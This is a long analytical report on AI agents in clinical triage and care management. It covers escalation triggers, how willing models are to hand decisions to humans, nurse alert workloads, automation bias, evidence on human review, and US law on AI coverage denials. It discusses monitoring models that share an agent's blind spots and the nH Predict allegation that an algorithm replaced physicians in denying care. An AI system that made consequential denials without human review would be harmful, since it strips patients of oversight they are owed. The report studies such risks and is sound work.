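Rules also miss patients who describe their symptoms vaguely. In the opinion column *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) argues that triage systems can be good at finding someone at risk of a heart attack but fail the woman who says she is "just off". Adding "just off" to the list of phrases would catch her, but it would also flag many people who only slept badly.

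When the set of rules is longer, an agent may choose the wrong one. Researchers at the University of California San Diego built a chatbot around 100 medical flowcharts from the American Medical Association. According to *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the chatbot followed the steps with over 99 percent accuracy in more than 30,000 simulated conversations. But it picked the correct flowchart only about 84 percent of the time, so in roughly one conversation in six it could have accurately followed the steps of the wrong one.

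**The model's own uncertainty** can trigger an escalation when no rule fits. For example, an agent might escalate to a nurse because it can't tell whether "just off" means tired or seriously ill. But this trigger fails when the model is confident and wrong. If it wrongly concludes with high confidence that Mrs. Doyle sleeps in her armchair because of a bad back, it will carry on booking her appointment.

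**A separate monitoring model** checks for danger while the agent handles the call. Infinitus (2026), a vendor, describes a system that gives every exchange a severity score based on a protocol used by nurse call centres, so it can reclassify a call about a prescription refill as an emergency partway through. This seems a good division of labour. In audits at Hippocratic AI, Mukherjee and colleagues also found far fewer errors about involving a human when other models checked the main one.

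Infinitus claims "a 0% under-triage rate" in real-world use. To judge that claim, a buyer would need to know how many emergencies occurred and how the company looked for ones its system hadn't flagged.

A monitor can also share the agent's blind spots. If both work from a transcript in which "can't breathe lying down" has become "can't read lying down", neither will notice the problem. A monitor may also respond to the wrong features. *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the senior author on a Mount Sinai study called ChatGPT Health's suicide alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The alerts appeared less reliably when users described how they intended to hurt themselves.

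**The patient's request for a person** is the simplest trigger for a handoff, and an agent should honour it the first time. It can ask whether the matter is urgent, but it shouldn't ask her to justify the request. A clinic that judges an agent by how many calls it finishes without staff gives the vendor a reason to make reaching a person harder. This trigger misses patients who don't realise they need help, and those who do may not want to bother a nurse on a Sunday.

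These triggers fail for different reasons, so a combination can catch more than any of them alone. Suppose fixed rules catch 60 percent of urgent calls and a monitor catches 75 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss 10 percent of the calls (0.4 × 0.25), so together they catch 90 percent. They catch less than that if they tend to miss the same calls.

The false alarms also add up. If the rules wrongly flag 3 percent of non-urgent calls and the monitor wrongly flags 7 percent, together they flag about 10 percent. Each extra trigger finds more urgent patients but also gives the nurses more work.

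### How willing are models to ask for help?

In *Act or Escalate?*, published in April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions. After each one, the model saw its own answer and chose whether to act on it or pass it to a human. The models predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate higher. An additional test used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

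In most tests, the model also received a hint about how reliable such a prediction was, for example that the lender approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers then worked out the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, with a low figure meaning that the model tends to act alone.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
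| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its prediction was little better than a coin toss, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, did so even when its prediction was 91 percent accurate. A model's size didn't predict its behaviour. The figures over 100 percent come from fitting a straight line to each model's choices, and mean that the model would usually escalate even if it was certain to be right.

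The models' average estimates of their own accuracy also varied, ranging from 76 to 97 percent without the hint, while their actual accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating 80 percent against an actual 78. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 on one group of Wikipedia comments. An agent that misjudges its accuracy this way could ask a human for help with Mrs. Doyle's ride but not with her breathing.

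Confidence didn't explain how often the models escalated decisions, either. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but still escalated most of its decisions, so a clinic would have to measure both confidence and escalation rate.

#### What improved their decisions

The researchers told models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking a human, which means a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75 percent. They then measured how often the models made the right choice about whether to escalate.

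| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of cost, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Both models did best when they knew the costs and could reason about them. Training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which it hadn't been trained on.

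This is less useful for care management than it sounds. When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model made up accuracy figures and its score fell to about 84 percent. It had learned the arithmetic but couldn't tell how reliable its predictions were. Nobody can give an agent a reliable accuracy figure for its interpretation of the remark about Mrs. Doyle's armchair unless the clinic has measured the agent's accuracy on many similar remarks.

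Serious symptoms also involve much higher cost ratios than the training, which used ratios of up to 50. The ratio in the earlier heart failure example was over 1,300, so the agent had to be more than 99.9 percent sure. None of these results suggests that a model can distinguish 99 percent certainty from 99.9 percent. It seems better to escalate such symptoms every time and use the model's uncertainty only when a mistake would do less harm.

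### Concern that builds over time

A nurse may worry about a patient who has been getting slightly worse every day, even if no single day looks alarming. In an April 2026 study, Subaharan and colleagues tried to give an agent a similar sensitivity to gradual decline. They used synthetic ward scenarios, in which a language model generated hourly readings for surgical patients and the researchers added random noise.

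A fixed formula turned each hour's blood pressure, oxygen level, breathing rate, temperature, mental state and urine output into a concern score between 0 and 1. The agent escalated the case when the score reached 0.6. The language model only wrote the notes and did not affect the score or the decision to escalate.

The simplest version used only the current reading. Another carried over part of the earlier concern:

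concern now = 0.3 × current risk + 0.7 × previous concern

A third version added momentum, so that concern which was already rising tended to keep rising.

| Version | Largest hourly jump in concern, on average | Hours from first concern to escalation, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| With carry-over | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| With carry-over and momentum | 0.22 | 2.3 |

Concern rose more smoothly in the versions with memory, which could help a nurse see that a patient has been getting worse for several hours. But these versions gave slightly less time between the first sign of concern and the escalation. Subaharan and colleagues prefer the version with momentum, although simple carry-over produced the smoothest curve. They didn't test whether nurses who saw the curves acted sooner.

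The momentum version also seems to have a flaw. It is meant to raise concern faster than it lowers it, but the published formula uses the faster setting whenever any of its three underlying scores drops. One of those scores is urgency, which drops when a patient's vital signs improve.

Memory can dangerously delay escalation when readings are far apart. Suppose a patient's risk jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. With simple carry-over, concern rises to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66, so the agent escalates at the third reading. That is two hours after the jump on a ward with hourly readings, but two days for Mrs. Doyle, who weighs herself once a day.

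So she needs a fixed rule for sudden gains. The agent could also track accumulated concern to catch slower gains, such as a pound a day for four days, which would never trigger a limit of three pounds in a day. When the agent escalates, its message to the nurse should include how long the trend has lasted.

### How many alerts can the nurses answer?

A clinic can usually make its triggers more or less sensitive. The hypothetical example below assumes 1,000 calls, 30 of them truly urgent, and ten minutes of nurse time per alert.

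| | Lower sensitivity | Higher sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 90% | 97% and 75% |
| Urgent calls caught | 27 | About 29 |
| Urgent calls missed | 3 | About 1 |
| False alarms | 97 | About 243 |
| Total alerts | 124 | About 272 |
| Nurse time | About 21 hours | About 45 hours |

The more sensitive setting catches about two more urgent patients and takes about 25 more nurse hours, or roughly 12 hours for each extra patient. That would probably be worthwhile if a missed case costs $20,000, under the earlier rule for when review is worth its cost. But the nurse would review about nine alerts to find each urgent patient, compared with fewer than five at the other setting, and may become less attentive as a result.

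But the calculation assumes that the clinic has the extra hours. Suppose its nurses have only 25 hours for these alerts, enough to answer 150. At the less sensitive setting, they can answer all 124 alerts and reach 27 urgent patients. At the more sensitive setting, they can answer only 55 percent of the alerts. If they take them in no particular order, they will reach about 16 urgent patients in time, fewer than at the less sensitive setting.

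Sorting the alerts by urgency would reduce this loss, but only as far as the sorting is accurate. A clinic should therefore choose its threshold and staffing together. If it can't pay for 45 hours, it should use the less sensitive setting, enrol fewer patients or reduce false alarms, for example by having the agent ask one more question before it escalates.

When alerts arrive matters as much as how many there are. If an agent made all 1,000 calls between nine and noon on Monday, the clinic would need about seven nurses that morning to keep up with the alerts, even at the less sensitive setting. Spreading the calls over five weekdays would produce about 25 alerts a day, or around four hours of work. Human callers never created this problem because they couldn't phone so many people at once.

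Nurses also need slack. If one nurse takes alerts that arrive at random and vary widely in length, with an average of ten minutes, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

wait = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) × 10 minutes

Here *u* is the share of her time she spends on alerts. Patients wait ten minutes on average when *u* is 50 percent, and an hour and a half when it is 90 percent. Warm handoffs would be impossible at 90 percent and difficult even at 50 percent, since ten minutes on hold is too long for a breathless patient.

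Sharing staff shortens waits considerably. If three nurses take alerts from a single queue and each is busy half the time, the same kind of calculation gives an average wait of less than two minutes. Small practices could share an on-call team. The software would assign each case to whichever nurse is free, so that one named person is still responsible for it.

### Duke's triage line

In the Duke Cancer Institute pilot that Hughes reported in December, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75 percent to 26 percent (Yesil, 2026, *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*). The agent, Sage, collects intake information and filters out nonclinical requests. Duke's rollout is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

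That could make patients safer, because when scheduling calls fill the line, someone with a serious side effect has to wait behind them. The two-thirds drop covers only direct contact with nurses, though. Some patients may have reached a nurse after the agent took their details, so the total number of patients nurses speak to may have fallen by less.

The drop in calls and the projected hours do not measure the important outcome, which is what happened to urgent calls among the 49 in every 100 that no longer went straight to a nurse. Yesil points out that a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy. Such a patient might mention that she feels a bit warm while asking to move an appointment. If the agent treats this as a scheduling request, the call still counts towards the reduction in the nurses' workload.

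A small error rate could affect many people. If a triage call takes ten minutes, 7,200 hours a year is about 43,000 calls. If the agent wrongly kept one in 1,000 of those patients from a nurse, it would affect about 43 people a year. The call length and error rate are assumptions to show scale, and the true number could be zero or much higher.

A hospital that wants to copy Duke should ask how many callers with urgent symptoms were sent elsewhere, and how long urgent callers waited for a nurse before and after the agent was introduced. It should evaluate the old system the same way, since patients may have hung up while they waited. The hospital should also ask what the agent decides. Ellipsis Health, which makes Sage, has announced that it can assess symptoms in real time with Clearstep's software. An agent that uses this function is judging urgency, so it needs much stronger evidence than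 one that only separates scheduling requests from other calls.

### Testing before launch

Before launch, clinicians should script emergencies for people to act out in calls to the agent. Some should be obvious, such as crushing chest pain. Others should be hidden in routine requests or described in everyday language, like Mrs. Doyle's armchair. The callers should have a range of accents, and some should call with a television on in the background. Some scripts should also sound alarming without being urgent, because otherwise an agent could pass by escalating every call.

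The number of scripts matters because, by the rule of three, an agent that catches all 30 scripted emergencies could still miss about 10 percent of emergencies, even among those like the ones in the scripts.

A handoff test should continue until a person speaks to the caller, because engineers can't find failed handoffs by reading what the agent wrote. In some runs, the nurse on call should not answer, so that the clinic can see whether the backup gets the alert. In others, the line should drop during the transfer.

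The clinic should repeat the scripts whenever the vendor changes the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how accurate a prediction had to be before a model usually acted alone, and found that GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points. A vendor that switched from one to the other could unintentionally change how often patients reach a nurse.

### Testing after launch

Once the agent is live, false alarms are easy to count because a nurse sees each one. To find missed cases, somebody has to review a sample of the calls the agent didn't escalate. In the example with 90 percent sensitivity, 876 calls weren't escalated and three of them were urgent. A random sample of 100 would have about a 70 percent chance of including none of the three, so a sample with no urgent calls is weak evidence that the agent missed none.

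Reviewers are more likely to find missed escalations if they listen to every call that came close to the threshold and every call in which the patient mentioned a symptom. They still need some calls chosen at random, because the software that selects calls for review may share the weakness that caused the miss. Mixing in escalated calls without labelling them would also help, because reviewers would have to judge each call for themselves.

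Finally, the clinic should measure the time to human contact. Thongprayoon and colleagues similarly recommend judging clinical agents by time to action as well as model accuracy. The clinic should report how many patients waited longer than the limit, including those nobody reached, with separate figures for nights and weekends. An average isn't enough, because if nine urgent patients speak to a nurse within five minutes and the tenth waits eight hours, the median is still five minutes or less. A supervisor could also make an unannounced test call on a Sunday afternoon, say that she slept in her armchair, and time how long a nurse takes to speak to her.

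## Does human review catch the agent's errors?

Human review catches some of an agent's errors, but probably far fewer than most clinics assume. In one experiment, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts that an AI had supposedly prepared for their patients. Review works best when the reviewer has more information about the case than the agent does and has time to use it.

Most safeguards for agents end with human review, such as a nurse approving the care plan, confirming a medication change or listening to calls that software has flagged. These safeguards rely on a competent person recognizing a wrong output when she sees one.

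Suppose Mrs. Doyle writes that she has gained four pounds and asks whether to worry. The agent drafts a reply telling her to cut down on salt and weigh herself again on Wednesday. To catch the error, the nurse needs time to read the draft and access to the source evidence, including the call in which Mrs. Doyle mentioned her armchair. The nurse also needs the skill to recognise fluid retention, and the authority to overrule the agent without having to defend herself to a manager who tracks how many cases she closes.

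The reviewer also has to pay attention, which is hard when errors are rare. If she reviews 50 drafts a day and 1 percent are wrong, she will see an error about every two days. If 0.1 percent are wrong, she will see about one a month. A more accurate agent therefore makes reviewing harder, because she has to stay alert through hundreds of correct drafts.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

An early study, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), examined how starting from a draft changes a doctor's reply. Six oncologists each answered 26 invented messages from cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's draft replies to 26 others. The doctors didn't know who or what had written the drafts. They considered 58 percent acceptable without changes, but thought that 11 of the 156 could cause severe harm, and one could cause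 death, if nobody corrected them.

The doctors edited the more harmful drafts more heavily, so they weren't approving everything blindly. But they kept most of the text. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. The edited replies also kept the drafts' emphasis on education and self-care, and were less likely than the doctors' own replies to propose a direct step such as coming in. Asked about the four pounds, a doctor who would have written "Please come in tomorrow" on her own might instead correct the draft's sentence about salt and send the rest.

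Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would catch known errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed 66.6 percent of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed the errors in all four. Yet 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

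According to epocrates, doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts without edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each error. So in roughly three cases out of ten, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treats an edit as proof of review would count those cases as successful reviews.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites work by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions and false statements at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each.

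The experiment was small, and the doctors may have been less careful because no patient could be hurt. But more than one draft in five was wrong, so they had more reminders to stay alert than most reviewers get. In the earlier heart failure example, if a nurse caught only a third of the patients the agent missed, nearly seven of every ten would go unnoticed, instead of three.

Clinicians in live practice often ignore AI drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that got no reply, which gave staff more to read.

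Choosing which drafts to use is a kind of review, and it seems to catch obvious errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports 0.69 errors per draft overall, but 0.27 per draft among those clinicians used. Subtle errors of clinical reasoning, such as missed escalations and missing advice about when to seek help, made up a larger share of the errors in the used drafts. These are the errors most likely to hurt a care-management patient. If an agent acts unless someone stops it, clinicians also can't reject a bad draft just by ignoring it.

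The way a reviewer makes corrections can also introduce errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling a model what to change took them less effort than editing the text themselves, but it introduced errors. A nurse who tells an agent to "make the plan more cautious" should therefore reread the whole plan.

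### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
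|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers made up the suggestions and set an unusually high error rate, so the percentages don't apply to a working clinic. But a clinic that runs a smooth two-week pilot also teaches its staff to trust the agent.

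Automation bias predates language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiogram machines that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drugs. Fluent, confident text might make the problem worse, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

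People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem in care management, where a nurse is likely to trust a chart summary more readily than a booking because the summary takes longer to check.

### When the pair does worse than one alone

The evidence suggests that adding a human reviewer can make results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

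The table compares the pair's performance with that of its better member working alone. Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium, and a negative value means that the pair did worse.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better one alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
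| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In the same experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, and that people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

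The arithmetic is unforgiving when the AI is usually right. Let *a* be the share of the agent's outputs that are correct, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. After review, the share of correct outputs is

*a* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*) × *d*

which is an improvement only if

(1 − *a*) × *d* > *a* × *f*

If the agent is right 99 percent of the time and the nurse fixes a third of its errors, her review improves accuracy only if *f*, the share of correct outputs she spoils, is below 0.34 percent, or about one in 300. The earlier rule for when review is worthwhile did not account for the errors she introduces.

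Accuracy doesn't fully measure safety, though, because some errors do more harm than others. If the nurse wrongly changes "call today" to "can wait", Mrs. Doyle may end up in an ambulance, while the opposite mistake wastes a phone call. A clinic could let a reviewer raise a case's urgency alone but require a second person's agreement to lower it.

The problem persists with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a gap of −0.35. Only 171 of its 1,955 results allowed that comparison. AI agents also did most of the analysis, and the human authors audited samples of only 30 papers at each step.

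*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors given a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

An agent's higher test score is not enough reason for a clinic to remove the nurse. The test may leave out what she knows about the patient, and in both of Vaccaro's analyses people with AI did better on average than people without it. But the results are a reason to be careful about review before action, since in over 95 percent of the experiments in the 2024 analysis a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Approval makes most sense where the nurse alone would do better than the agent alone, as she probably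 would in deciding which of Mrs. Doyle's problems to tackle first.

Dividing the work between the nurse and the agent may be better than having both do all of it. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and doesn't prove that the division caused the difference. For Mrs. Doyle, the agent could collect her weights and answers, and the nurse could decide how urgent they are before seeing the agent's rating. If the nurse and the agent disagreed, someone would have a reason to phone Mrs. Doyle.

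*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if she doesn't fail on the same cases as the first for the same reasons. A nurse who reads only the transcript shares the agent's blind spots, so she would be more useful if she also listened to a minute of the call.

### When the AI checks the clinician

A clinician can instead do the work and have the AI look for mistakes. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a button called AI Consult into its medical records. When a clinician clicked it, GPT-4o commented on the notes so far, and the clinician could use or ignore the advice. Staff used the button in 46.8 percent of visits between July and September 2024.

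In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits. The clinicians' initial notes raised a safety concern in 547 of them. The system's advice matched local guidelines in 99 percent of visits, but clinicians changed nothing in response in 62 percent. The final notes reduced or removed the original risk in only 118 of the 547 visits (22 percent).

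The tool also gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians followed it fully or partly in 67 (58 percent). They seem to have been much more willing to follow bad advice than good. This may be partly because they could follow some bad advice without changing their plan, whereas good advice usually required a change. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases that reviewers had called major and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes.

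By these counts the tool did more good than harm, and follow-up found no patients hurt by the harmful advice. But the study had no comparison group without the tool, and clinicians may have chosen to use the tool for harder cases. Only 14 of the patients were 60 or older, so the study provides little evidence about people with several chronic conditions.

For high-risk calls, having an AI review a nurse's work seems safer than having a nurse review an agent's. If a nurse interviews Mrs. Doyle and the AI misses something in the note, Mrs. Doyle still gets ordinary nursing care, as long as the AI doesn't lead the nurse to abandon a good decision. But when an agent does the interview, any error the nurse misses reaches the patient. An AI also doesn't get bored, and it could read every note at about half a cent per visit, based on the model in Kenya.

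Having the AI check the nurse's notes saves no nursing time, because the nurse still makes the call. The AI can also only check what she writes down. If she writes "sleeping in armchair", it can suggest asking whether Mrs. Doyle can breathe lying flat, but if she writes "sleeping well", it has no reason to suggest the question.

### From doing the work to supervising it

Clinics usually buy agents to save staff time, but supervising them takes up some of the time saved. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany. The clinicians expected agents to take over much of the scheduling and documentation, and hoped for more time with patients. They also expected to spend time checking entries, correcting them and handling cases the agent couldn't.

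The physicians and nurses expected to remain responsible for decisions the agent made. Physicians mostly talked about having to answer for a bad outcome. Nurses pointed out that patients would bring complaints to them, even if the agent had made the decision. One nurse worried that she would never feel finished, because the agent would keep running after her shift and she would wonder what it was doing.

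These were mostly predictions by volunteers, not reports from people who already supervised agents, but arithmetic supports them. At four minutes per transcript, a nurse responsible for 200 calls a day would need more than 13 hours to read them all. She would be responsible for many calls she had not reviewed, which is unfair to her and doesn't protect patients.

The people Mache and colleagues interviewed wanted to know why an agent had acted, to be able to overrule it, and to have a clear list of what it may do alone. They also asked for training in how it fails. One nurse described automation bias: "The danger is that people stop questioning the system because it usually works."

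Skill may also become harder to maintain. Kantor suggests that oversight may be at its best now, because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread. A nurse who has made 2,000 calls to heart failure patients knows why the armchair matters, but a successor who has only read an agent's summaries might not. Care managers should therefore keep making some routine calls themselves, even when an agent could make them.

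### What could make review better

**Citations to the record** let reviewers check a statement faster, which should reduce deference to the AI if people defer most when checking is hard. But the cited entry can itself be wrong. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added synthetic AI-written notes to old hospital records. Unsupported possible diagnoses in those notes passed into later AI summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect them.

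Suppose an agent writes "possible asthma" after one of Mrs. Doyle's calls, and next month's summary repeats it with a link to the note. The nurse clicks the link, sees the same words and accepts the summary, although no clinician ever suspected asthma. This is another reason to label an agent's notes as agent-written and link them to the call recording.

Explanations are a weaker safeguard than citations. To catch errors, reviewers need explanations that help them reject wrong advice, but *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not undo the damage from biased AI recommendations. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, but explanations could raise average performance simply by persuading people to accept advice that is usually right.

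**Forced checks of key fields** make the reviewer complete a specific task before she can approve. For example, she might have to enter Mrs. Doyle's last two weights from the scale's log and answer whether anyone asked Mrs. Doyle how she slept. This could help with omissions, because a busy reviewer otherwise has to think of the missing question herself. However, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites the closest evidence, a trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people stop and reconsider, didn't reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Copying a number from its source is a more concrete task, so it may work better, but a clinic should limit such checks to a few fields or staff will click through them.

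The evidence for **random audits** is better, at least on whether clinics can carry them out. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in which 31 physicians used software that listens to visits and drafts the notes. The physicians rated 356 drafts and found errors with a risk of serious harm in 5.3 percent. Filling in the rating form took a median of 38 seconds. A care manager auditing an agent's call would need much longer, because she wasn't on the call and would have to listen to it first.

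According to the vendor's data, physicians left 14.9 percent of notes unedited. If they were equally likely to edit notes with and without serious errors, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The true number is probably lower, since physicians have more reason to edit a note that contains a serious error.

The average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. A physician at the low end may have had good drafts or may have stopped reading them, and a clinic can only find out which by auditing the notes. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for changes in these rates over time. Most physicians in their study rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite reminders, so a clinic that wants audits should schedule time for them.

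A second language model could audit every case, but it shouldn't do so alone. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models acting as judges are poor at noticing what a clinical note leaves out. None of the five kinds of fix tested, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, made the models reliable enough to use on individual notes.

**Planted test errors** would measure the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which the other remedies can't do. The clinic inserts a known mistake into a draft and records whether the reviewer finds it. The experiment by Biro and colleagues used much the same method, but there don't seem to be any trials of it as a routine safeguard for AI review. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, because they would see errors more often.

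A clinic would need to plant quite a few errors to estimate how often its nurses catch them. If they caught 20 of 30, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 81 percent. The software would have to stop each planted error from reaching a patient or the record, and staff should know that the tests are happening. Nurses would reasonably resent it if managers used the results to punish individuals.

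**Reviewers need a cap on cases** because each check takes time. If checking a call properly takes five minutes, a nurse can check at most 72 calls in six hours, and fewer with breaks. Apparently no published evidence shows what the cap should be for this kind of work. A clinic could plant errors and compare what share of them its nurses catch on days with 30 cases and on days with 60. If the catch rate falls sharply on the busier days, the cap should be closer to 30, even if the agent then makes fewer calls.

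## Where do law and payment rules require a human?

American law requires a human most clearly when an insurer refuses to pay for care. No general law requires a person to make or check a care management call. However, Medicare's main monthly payment for this work depends on staff time, which gives clinics a financial reason to keep people involved.

Together, the law and payment rules require five things: a human decision, a clinical worker's time, disclosure that the caller is an AI, consent to the call, and evidence that the software is safe. A clinic can meet one requirement and still violate another. For example, an agent that tells Mrs. Doyle it is an AI at the start of a call might still need her consent to the call, and authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to tell her that her weight gain can wait.

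### Refusing to pay for care

California's SB 1120 has the clearest requirement for a human decision. Health plans and disability insurers may use AI in utilization management, but the AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that judgment, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

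It is less clear whether software may approve a request by itself. The ban doesn't mention approvals, but the next sentence allows only licensed professionals to make any "determination of medical necessity". A plan that refuses a doctor's request in writing must also name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number. This modestly discourages signing denials without proper review, since someone who signs hundreds a day can expect calls about them.

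Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, has a similar federal rule. Before a plan refuses any part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with a current licence must review the decision, according to FindLaw's January 2025 copy of the regulation.

According to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility, but it can't end her coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess her condition. If she appeals, the insurer has to prove that ending coverage was right.

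CMS later proposed more specific limits on AI for 2026 but dropped them, the American Society of Hematology reported. The agency's 2027 rule, issued in April 2026, rolled back some health equity requirements for utilization management, according to AAMC's *CMS Releases CY27 MA and Part D Policy and Technical Changes*. Insurers therefore still work mainly under the general requirement for a licensed reviewer and the 2024 explanation.

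#### The nH Predict lawsuit

Patients can have trouble finding out whether a person made a coverage decision. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a post on a blog critical of insurers, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to deny care. The program compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

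The complaint's widely quoted "90 percent error rate" is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a reviewer reversed. Only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower.

The court dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The case therefore rests on the insurer's own promise of a human decision, not on an AI statute.

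The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the nH Predict tool to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce documents from its internal AI review board, but not the tool's source code. A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, has denied that the tool makes coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

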